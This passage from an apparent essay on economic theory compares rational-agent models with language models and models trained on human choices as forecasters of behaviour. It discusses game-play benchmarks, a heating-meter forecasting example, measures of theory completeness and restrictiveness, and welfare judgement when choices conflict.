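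The models in these experiments made their own choices, so the results don't show whether they would expect people to choose the same way. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested prediction directly. They gave 20 models records of people playing economic games and answering personality questionnaires, along with problems from an economics contest. The table compares an older and a newer model from each of two companies. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 100.

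| | GPT-4.1 | GPT 5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics problems solved | 78% | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| Error in predicting a person's next move in a repeated game | 18.1 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 17.7 |
| Error in predicting a person's first move from their play in other games | 27.1 | 25.5 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| Questionnaire answers predicted from age, sex and similar facts | 29% | 32% | 30% | 31% |

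GPT 5.6 Sol was much better than GPT-4.1 at economics but, as one might fear, clearly worse at predicting a person's next move. However, it was slightly better at the other two kinds of prediction, and Claude Opus 5 predicted next moves better than its predecessor. A more consistent fault was that the leading general-purpose models predicted too little variety, with a spread only 53 to 70 per cent as wide as the spread among people.

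Other studies also disagree about whether more capable models predict people better. In *SimBench* (2025), skill at simulating people had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on a test of broad knowledge and 0.48 with scores in competition mathematics, though across only eight models. In the 11 experiments that allowed a check, *CogGym* (2026) found no sign that models fit people badly because they outperform them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fitted people better where it was more accurate relative to them. By contrast, *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that smaller models often simulated how people handle passwords and privacy better than larger ones, although the differences were small. Knowing a lot about people probably helps with most forecasts, while skill at calculation helps less and can hurt when the people being predicted don't calculate.

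### Games against people

Games are a harder test because each player has to think about what the other will do. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) uses a game in which people are known to depart from equilibrium. Two players choose at the same time, and one version has these payoffs.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
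| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top and Bottom each half the time, however large the top prize is, and Column plays Left only one time in eight. If the $80 prize led Row to favour Top, Column would always play Right, and Row would then do better with Bottom. When the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt ran a game with the same payoff ratios in 2001, 96 per cent of people in Row's position chose Top.

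Foster tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models. When they reasoned first, they chose Top between 95 and 99.7 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as people do. In other tests, the models behaved less like people. When the top prize was only $20, so that neither action stood out, the three commercial models nearly always picked whichever one the prompt listed first. When Foster told them to choose an option with a given probability, such as two-thirds, they almost always took the likelier option, whereas people tend to match the odds. Many copies of such a model would therefore behave far more uniformly than a group of people.

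*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' play with records of 411 people who had played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against simple computer opponents whose moves followed exploitable patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they detected the patterns sooner, though people eventually reached about the same win rate. GPT-OSS 120B, a smaller open model, did worse than people and got worse as the game went on. Neither people nor models beat chance against the most complicated opponent.

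Cooperation varies far more from model to model. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people. The human figure is only a rough guide because it comes from earlier single-round experiments, while the models played repeatedly.

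The models differ more in the last round of a repeated game, because nobody can punish a defection after it. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in that round, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did. Anthropic's models were closer to people in the ultimatum game, where they offered 40 to 50 per cent of the money and people offer about 40 per cent on average.

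*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) compared how people and four open models played all 144 games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. As the games got more complicated, people and three of the models became less likely to choose the action that game theory recommends, to almost the same degree. The fourth model, GPT-OSS, kept choosing it nearly every time, which made it the least human of the four on this measure. But in games where the players need to coordinate, GPT-OSS did so in 44 to 56 per cent of pairings, close to the 47 to 53 per cent for people, while the other three models did so in only 17 to 33 per cent.

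Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen studies and found that models were usually fairer than people, more cooperative, or closer to equilibrium. Teo argues that models reproduce the textbook solution, while people depart from it because they can't do the full calculation. This explanation fits the games where models play closer to equilibrium, but not the fairness results. A model that could keep everything but gives away more than people do is further from the textbook's selfish player than they are. Correcting a forecast by assuming that people are a bit less rational than the model would therefore sometimes move the forecast in the wrong direction.

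### Training a model on human choices

An alternative is to train a model on what people chose. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this in *Centaur*, training one of Meta's open Llama models on transcripts of psychology experiments, which contain the instructions people read and the choices they made. Pirolli (2025) reports in *Not Even Wrong* that the data covered over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and that Centaur outperformed the specialised models psychologists had built for single tasks.

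Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on tasks that differed from its training. One retold a familiar experiment about spaceships as a story about magic carpets. Another gave people three options where the training data had only two, and a third used logic questions of a kind Centaur had not been trained on. Centaur predicted people's answers better than the original Llama model in all three.

Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people's choices by understanding the tasks. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in several tasks with an instruction to give the same letter every time. A system that followed instructions would have given that letter, but Centaur often still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions. It may have been relying on patterns in their earlier choices. If people in some task repeat their last choice 70 per cent of the time, a model that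 always predicts a repeat will be right 70 per cent of the time without using the instructions. Centaur did predict best with the original instructions, so it was not ignoring them completely.

Pirolli calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar complaint about an experiment in which some people plan two steps ahead and others repeat whatever choice was rewarded last time. Centaur has no explicit mechanism for that kind of planning, yet it reproduces the human mixture of planners and repeaters. Friedman would not have objected to this. Someone who only wants to forecast what similar people will do in a similar task can use Centaur without assuming that it plans as people do, just as a theorist can predict a billiard player's shots without assuming that the player works out the physics.

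Compared with other models, Centaur is good at predicting groups and poor at predicting individuals, almost the reverse of a general-purpose model. Huang and colleagues found that its predictions had 93 per cent of the spread seen among people. It ranked second of 20 models at matching the overall pattern of people's answers but eighteenth at predicting individuals, where Claude Opus 5 ranked first. A shop deciding how much to stock might reasonably prefer Centaur, but a doctor worried about one patient would prefer Claude Opus 5.

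### New conditions

A structural model can mispredict what people will do under new conditions if it leaves out something they care about, as happened with the commuters who were expected to walk to BART stations. But its assumptions are written down, so someone can find the fault.

A model like Centaur needs no theory of what people want, so it can pick up habits that no economist has put into a formula. But it is given only a written description of a new policy. If it relies more on patterns in earlier choices than on that description, it will forecast the old behaviour under the new policy. Lucas criticised the statistical models of the 1970s for the same error. For an entirely new offer, there are no earlier choices to rely on.

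Direct comparisons are scarce and don't clearly favour either side. In *S1CogBench*, Hou (2026) tested Minitaur, a smaller model trained on the same data as Centaur. In one task, people choose repeatedly between two options and learn from the rewards. Minitaur typically gave about 66 per cent probability to the person's actual choice, and a simple learning formula fitted to 25 people gave 67 per cent. In another task, people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Minitaur gave 26 per cent probability to the person's actual choice, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, but this was still the best result among the seven open models Hou tested. The model that sorted the cards most accurately under the standard settings predicted people's choices worse than guessing would.

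Most tests of models trained on behaviour use new people in familiar settings. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) evaluates a more recent model, Chiron, in 29 domains. Its training data covered 25 of those domains, but with different people.

A structural model can do well in unfamiliar settings if it describes how people think. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 238 people to judge who was likely to win at a set of 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants. Their model, which looks one move ahead and simulates about six games before answering, explained 81 per cent of the variation in people's judgements, about as much as the noise in the data allowed. A version that searched about five moves ahead, as an expert might, played better but explained only 65 per cent.

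### An offer to tenants

Suppose a housing association asks an AI assistant to forecast how many of its 1,000 tenants will accept heating meters in place of a fixed charge of $110 a month. With a meter, a tenant would pay $80 in most months and $160 in cold months, which are one in four, for an average of $100. An assistant that expects tenants to compare averages would forecast that nearly all, say 950, will accept.

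Now suppose that many tenants judge the offer by how it compares with their present bill, and that losses weigh twice as much with them as gains. They would save $30 three months in four and pay $50 extra in the fourth, so to them the offer is worth

¾ × 30 − 2 × ¼ × 50 = −2.5

They turn it down. Some may also have no savings to cover a $160 bill, which is a good reason to refuse. If 600 tenants decline after the association has bought 950 meters at $150 each, it has wasted $82,500 on the 550 it can't use.

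The forecast would also mislead the association about how to improve the offer. The association could take $7.50 off every metered bill or cap bills at $130, which would cost the same on average. The two changes are equally good for someone who compares averages, but they may not be for a tenant who weighs losses three times as heavily as gains.

| | Saving in an ordinary month | Extra cost in a cold month | Value to this tenant |
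|---|---|---|---|
| $7.50 off every bill | $37.50 | $42.50 | −3.75 |
| Bills capped at $130 | $30.00 | $20.00 | +7.50 |

The cap would persuade this tenant and the discount would not, but an assistant that assumes everyone compares averages has no reason to recommend the cap.

The assistant could then make another mistake, one that Liu and colleagues found when models infer preferences from choices. If it assumes the 600 tenants refused for a rational reason, it may conclude that they expect to use a lot of heating and advise the association to raise their fixed charge. The tenants would then pay more because the assistant had misread their caution.

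Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Describing the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, instead of a routine replacement, made the models more than twice as likely on average to choose the premium version. People shift in the same direction. But theory and earlier research suggest that people who see a purchase this way also care less about price and more about quality, and the models showed both changes in only 26 per cent of the combinations tested. A shop that relied on such a model might correctly predict that a new advertisement would help but still set the wrong price. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites evidence that models are easier to nudge than people. If so, the shop might also overestimate how much the advertisement would help.

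The housing association could have tested the forecast cheaply by first offering meters to 50 randomly chosen tenants. The forecast implied that 47 or 48 of them would accept. About 20 would have accepted, and the association would have learned that the forecast was wrong before it ordered the rest of the meters.

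## What the cases share, where they differ and how economists changed their methods

The table sets out the seven cases from economics and the two from AI.

| Case | What the model predicted or implied | Assumption that failed | Kind of rejection | Repair | Standing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allais's gambles | Choices in the two pairs match | How people treat risk: the independence axiom | In behaviour, and for some on reflection | Weights in place of probabilities | Pattern varies with the gambles; economists dispute whether it is a mistake |
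| Small bets | People who always refuse a small bet refuse absurdly good large ones | How people treat risk: only total wealth matters | On reflection | Reference dependence | Widely used, but taste or error is unresolved |
| Ultimatum game | Responders accept any positive offer | What people want: only their own money | In behaviour, and on reflection | Dislike of inequality | Refusals are real but fade at very high stakes; motives disputed |
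| Smoking | Informed smokers are carrying out a plan | How people treat time: plans stay consistent | Of the account and the policy | Present bias | Sales data cannot separate the two models |
| Commuting | A repainted bus wins over drivers | How errors are distributed: independently | On reflection | Nested and mixed logit | Standard tools |
| Fines and payments | Fines deter and payments attract | What an incentive means | In behaviour, and in survey answers | Incentives that inform people or crowd out motives | The ordinary price effect often wins |
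| School matching | Applicants rank places honestly | Whether people understand the procedure | In behaviour | Clearer explanations, simpler procedures | Partial success |
| Reward learning | Choices reveal wants, apart from random slips | How errors are distributed: at random | Of the account | Models of known biases, survey answers | Works where the bias is known and detectable |
| Language models as forecasters | People take the gamble with the higher average payout | How people treat risk | In behaviour | Training on human choices | Good in familiar tasks, little tested in new ones |

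The assumption that people maximise held up fairly well. In most cases, a narrower assumption that economists had added to get a prediction failed. This gives defenders of the models some support, but it also shows that "people do what they prefer" predicts little until somebody specifies the preferences.

Economists settled some of these cases much more easily than others. They accepted nested logit quickly because they could check its forecasts against the number of people who took the bus. They still argue about Allais's gambles, small bets and smoking, where a better fit to behaviour cannot show whether the behaviour is a taste or a mistake. Reward learning uses a formula from the commuting models but belongs with the unsettled cases, because its developers need to know what people want as well as what they will click.

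Nearly every repair also gave the modeller something extra to choose, which made a good fit weaker evidence for the model. Economists have responded by testing models on data not used to fit them and by measuring how much a theory rules out.

### Forecasting an experiment with its results held back

Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid poor families whose children attended school. It started in randomly chosen villages, so economists could measure its effect by comparing them with the rest. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin used that measurement to test a structural model in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006).

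Their model describes how parents decide whether to have another child and whether to send their children to school. They estimated it only on families that had never received the subsidy. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, these were families in the control group and, before the payments began, those in the treatment group. The model could treat the subsidy as a change in the wage a child gives up by going to school.

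Todd and Wolpin then added the subsidy to the model and compared its predictions with the experiment's results. The predicted effects were close to the measured ones, so the researchers could also use the model to estimate the effects of subsidies that Mexico had never tried, which they could not do with the experiment alone.

The experiment had ended years before they published, so only their own discipline kept them from using its results in the model. McFadden's team could not have seen the outcome, because it made its forecast before BART opened. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, instead used the experimental data to estimate their model. This lets economists estimate directly how parents respond to a grant, but they can no longer use the same data as an independent test of the forecast.

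### Measuring whether a theory explains or merely bends

A good score on new data can still mislead, because a theory flexible enough to fit any pattern will usually do well once it has seen enough examples. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang, with several co-authors, therefore proposed two measures. *Completeness* is the share of the achievable improvement in prediction that a theory delivers:

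completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best)

Each E is an average prediction error. E_naive is the error of a crude rule, such as valuing every gamble at its average payout, and E_best is the error of the best possible prediction from the same information.

E_best is rarely zero, because people differ. In a Zurich experiment from 2003, 179 people valued a 95 per cent chance of 20 Swiss francs at anything from 1 franc to 20, with an average of 15.16. No theory that knows only the gamble can predict each of those answers. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, estimate the best achievable error with a lookup table, which for a gamble like this just predicts the average answer. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, report squared errors of 98.32 for the naive rule, 63.75 for prospect theory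 and 61.87 for the lookup table on the Zurich data. Prospect theory's completeness is therefore

(98.32 − 63.75) / (98.32 − 61.87) = 0.95

*Restrictiveness* measures how badly a theory fits data that nobody produced. The researcher invents many sets of answers at random, within some limits of common sense, and fits the theory to each:

restrictiveness = average of (theory's error on invented data / naive rule's error on the same data)

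A theory that can fit anything scores 0, and a theory that does no better than the naive rule scores 1.

Suppose people are asked to value two gambles, a coin toss for $10 or nothing and a 10 per cent chance of $50. Both pay $5 on average, so the naive rule predicts an answer of $5 for each. Everyone says $4 for the coin toss and $7 for the long shot, so E_best is zero. Two theories, each with one number to fit, try to explain these answers. The "caution" theory holds that people multiply every average payout by the same factor, and the "long-shot" theory holds that they value even odds correctly but misjudge small chances. The table shows how much of the naive rule's squared error remains after fitting each theory to four invented sets of answers.

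| Values of coin toss and long shot | Caution theory | Long-shot theory |
|---|---|---|
| Invented: $8 and $6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Invented: $4 and $8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Invented: $7 and $7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Invented: $3 and $7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Restrictiveness (average of the four) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Real: $4 and $7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Completeness (1 minus the row above) | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The theories are equally restrictive, but the long-shot theory explains far more of what people said. A theory with both numbers free would fit the real answers perfectly, but it would fit every invented set just as well, so the fit would be no evidence for it. Its completeness would be 1 and its restrictiveness 0.

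On the Zurich gambles, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang found the following.

| | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Prospect theory, probability weights only | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Prospect theory, weights and a curved value function | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The full version of prospect theory removes 71 per cent of the naive rule's error even when fitted to random data, which makes the 95 per cent it removes on real data less impressive. Most of its success comes from the probability weights. Adding the value curve raises completeness by 0.04 but lowers restrictiveness by 0.20, so the gain in fit seems too small to justify the added flexibility. The theory is more restrictive for gambles with three prizes, at 0.50.

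A more accurate model isn't always less restrictive. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang also compared models of how people play an unfamiliar game. In one, players differ in how many steps ahead they think. In a simpler one, every player responds, with logit errors, to an opponent they assume moves at random. The simpler model fitted real play better and was more restrictive.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) lists several other problems where economic theories predict behavior almost as accurately as machine learning, including how people value simple gambles and how much they cooperate on average in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The theories are much less accurate than machine learning for gambles with unknown odds and for first-time play in many games.

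Both measures depend on which naive rule is used. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) used the midpoint between a gamble's two prizes as the naive rule instead of the average payout. Against this cruder rule, expected utility's completeness rose to 0.62, largely because average payouts alone scored 0.49.

Einsiedler's main point is that economists have views about a theory's parameters as well as its formula, and those views rule out much of what the formula alone would allow. Einsiedler therefore drew parameters at random from ranges based on published estimates, instead of fitting them to the Zurich answers.

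| | Completeness, fitted | Completeness, published parameters | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.97 | 0.64 | 66% |
| Expected utility | 0.62 | 0.52 | 85% |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.63 | 0.02 | 3% |

Disappointment aversion is a theory in which people give extra weight to results that fall short of what the gamble was worth to them. It fits the Zurich answers about as well as expected utility but would have been almost useless for predicting them. Prospect theory predicts them much better with published parameter estimates, though some of those estimates come from the Zurich experiment itself. When Einsiedler drew the parameters evenly from the whole permitted range, prospect theory predicted worse than the midpoint rule. Much of its predictive power therefore comes from the parameter values economists have estimated.

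Testing a theory with parameter values from earlier studies would also have answered most of Shaked's complaint about how Fehr and Schmidt chose theirs.

### Carrying a model to a new setting

Economists often defend their models by arguing that the models capture something general, so an estimate from one place will work in another. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with data on how 44 groups of people valued gambles. It compared expected utility and prospect theory with two machine-learning methods, one of them a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

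When fitted and tested on the same group, both machine learning methods predicted better than both economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups, although prospect theory's error was on average only 6 per cent larger than the random forest's. The order changed when Andrews and colleagues fitted the theories and methods to one group and used them to predict another. In an earlier version of the paper, Andrews and colleagues (2022) compared these errors with the lowest error that any of the theories or methods achieved when fitted to the new group. In nine transfers out of ten, prospect theory's error was between 1.02 and 2.62 times that benchmark. The random forest's was between 1.02 and 6.42 times, so it could predict just as well but sometimes had much larger errors.

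In data from 30 countries where almost everyone valued the same gambles, all the methods transferred about equally well, which suggests that the random forest had not learned the quirks of one group of people. The economic theories had their largest advantage when the methods had to learn from one gamble and predict another.

An example adapted from the paper shows why. Suppose people value a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree fitted only to this answer will predict that they value every gamble at $3, including one that pays $20 with a 10 per cent chance and $10 otherwise, although nobody can win less than $10 from it. Expected utility, fitted to the same answer, predicts about $10.90.

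Policy research offers similar evidence. *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (2018) imagines a planner in Morocco who wants advice on a school subsidy. The planner has the full results of the Mexican experiment, but for Morocco has only background facts and the school attendance of families that were not offered payments. The study checks the advice from each method against a real Moroccan experiment, valuing an extra year of school at about $1,000. Liang reports that structural models led to better advice than machine learning did.

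These comparisons used machine-learning methods with no prior training, whereas newer models have had a great deal. In *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, Aguiar (2026) used, without changing its settings, a Google model that had learned from artificial tables of data. The test data came from 1,000 American adults who had made choices about risk, delay, losses and sharing money, among other things. Aguiar hid each person's choices in one area and had the model predict them from that person's other choices. Its error was 17 per cent lower than the error from guessing the typical answer, and this advantage disappeared when Aguiar shuffled the visible choices between people.

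Aguiar then replaced the model's last stage with a single utility rule and logit errors, the same for every kind of choice. This kept 85 per cent of the improvement, and 78 per cent when the rule was fitted without any answers from the hidden area. But the underlying model was still given 100 other people's answers to each hidden question, so the test doesn't show how well this method would predict responses to an offer that nobody has yet received.

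Hybrids may turn out to be the best approach. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* trains a neural network on data simulated from an economic theory and then adjusts it with real data. The hybrid was clearly better at pricing financial options than either the theory or a network trained on real data alone. For now, economic structure seems most useful when the new questions differ from the old ones, and much less useful when only the people differ.

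### Judging welfare when choices conflict

None of these tests shows whether an accurate theory describes what people want or the mistakes they make. Standard welfare economics relies on revealed preference, which gives conflicting answers when the same person chooses differently depending on how the question is put. In the late 2000s Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed using choices as the evidence even when they conflict. Under their rule, one option is better for a person than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available.

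Suppose someone would pay at most $4 for a mug but, once they own it, would not sell it for less than $7. Their choices as buyer and seller both favour the mug over $3 and $8 over the mug. Between $4 and $7 the choices conflict, so the rule does not rank the mug against the money. An economist can narrow the gap by discarding choices that rest on a mistake. If the owner held out for $7 only because they wrongly thought the mug was an antique, the economist can discard that choice and keep the $4 valuation.

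In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call the remaining choices the *welfare-relevant domain*. Tests can remove a choice from this domain but never certify one as sound. A test can therefore be useful even if it misses some mistakes, but one that wrongly flags good choices is dangerous because officials may use it to overrule people. They also prefer "improvable" to "mistaken" because a shortcut that saves effort may be sensible even if someone with more time could do better.

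They compared three tests in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. The tests checked whether people understood their options, how confident they were in their choice, and, following Oprea's approach, whether the same pattern appeared in a task without risk. They applied all three to people's refusal of small bets and to a pattern related to Allais's, in which people switch to the riskier gamble when both chances of winning shrink.

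The three tests gave different results. Checking people's understanding gave no reason to call either pattern improvable, but Oprea's approach flagged both. The confidence test flagged people who did not show the patterns.

Each test also had its own faults. The check on understanding was reliable within its limits, but in the riskless tasks it missed many choices that people could clearly have improved. Low confidence often meant that people were unsure how the gamble would turn out or liked both options about equally. The patterns in the riskless tasks shrank sharply among people who understood that there was no risk, which supports Oprea's critics more than Oprea.

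That leaves economists with one fairly trustworthy but narrow test. It can help an employee who wrongly believes the company has already enrolled them in its pension scheme, but it is much less useful to a smoker who knows the risks, resolves to quit and smokes anyway.

### The rational agent inside

In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised behavioural economists for basing much of this work on the idea that each person has an inner rational agent, with consistent preferences that psychology keeps from showing. As Dietrich and colleagues explain, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein want policy to make people better off "as judged by themselves", which they take to mean what people would choose with full attention, information and self-control. Economists who reason this way rarely say what mental process would produce those choices, or why the choices would be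 consistent.

Diners in a cafeteria may tend to choose whatever comes first on the counter. Even a diner who knows everything about the cake and the fruit, and reasons perfectly, may find the cake more tempting when it is at the front. That diner has made no error to correct, so there may be no "true" preference to recover. Economists can't infer one from inconsistent choices either because, as with Allais's gambles, the inconsistency doesn't show which choice to correct.

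Sunstein replied in 2018 that many cases are simpler than this. A driver using satellite navigation, for example, has a destination, and the directions help the driver reach it. Sunstein accepted that in other cases people have no settled preference until someone arranges the options. This distinction seems fair, though it does not resolve the hardest cases.

Bernheim's approach instead discards choices made under a misunderstanding and accepts that the rest may conflict. It does not try to work out what a perfect version of the person would choose. But Bernheim and colleagues define an improvable choice as one that a planner who knew the person's objectives would make differently, which still assumes that the person has objectives to know. This assumption does little harm as long as the only usable test is for factual misunderstandings.

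The objection is stronger against economists who try to reconstruct a hidden preference. Wakker would estimate the distortions in people's choices and subtract them, and Gruber and Köszegi would judge smokers by their long-run plans. Both approaches need a reason to treat one part of the person as the one that counts. The Bonn experiment on axioms suggests that many people would not recognise the consistent agent as themselves. Herweg and colleagues could classify about half of their subjects, and 52 per cent of those intentionally broke at least one axiom.

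Sugden would rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people, whatever people then prefer. This avoids guessing at hidden wishes, but it cannot settle every question. If employees can freely join or leave a pension scheme, they have much the same opportunities whether or not the company enrols them automatically, so this standard gives the company little help in choosing the default it has to set.

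### The value of a model that can fail

Defenders of rational-agent models can point out that most of the criticism depended on the models being written down. Allais, Rabin and the critics of the logit rule started from stated assumptions and derived a conclusion that people would not accept. Train traced most of the error in the BART forecast to people walking to stations. Economists could repair the models because they knew which part was wrong, and many of the repairs kept the rest of the model.

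Researchers have begun to automate the search for such failures. Liang describes an algorithm by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan that looks for choices expected utility cannot explain. This search is possible only because the theory makes definite predictions. The algorithm rediscovered Allais's example and found others that nobody had documented. In experiments, people's choices did violate the theory on the examples it generated.

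Fudenberg and Liang used machine learning to find where a simple model of first-time play failed and to improve it. The model assumes that each player expects the opponent to move at random. They looked at the games where an algorithm predicted people's play correctly and the model did not. In those games, people acted as if they disliked risk. Once Fudenberg and Liang added risk aversion to the model, it predicted as well as the algorithm and continued to do well in new games.

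Writing a model down doesn't guarantee that anyone will test it hard. Economists fitted the rational-addiction equation to cigarette sales for ten years before Auld and Grootendorst published their test of it on milk.
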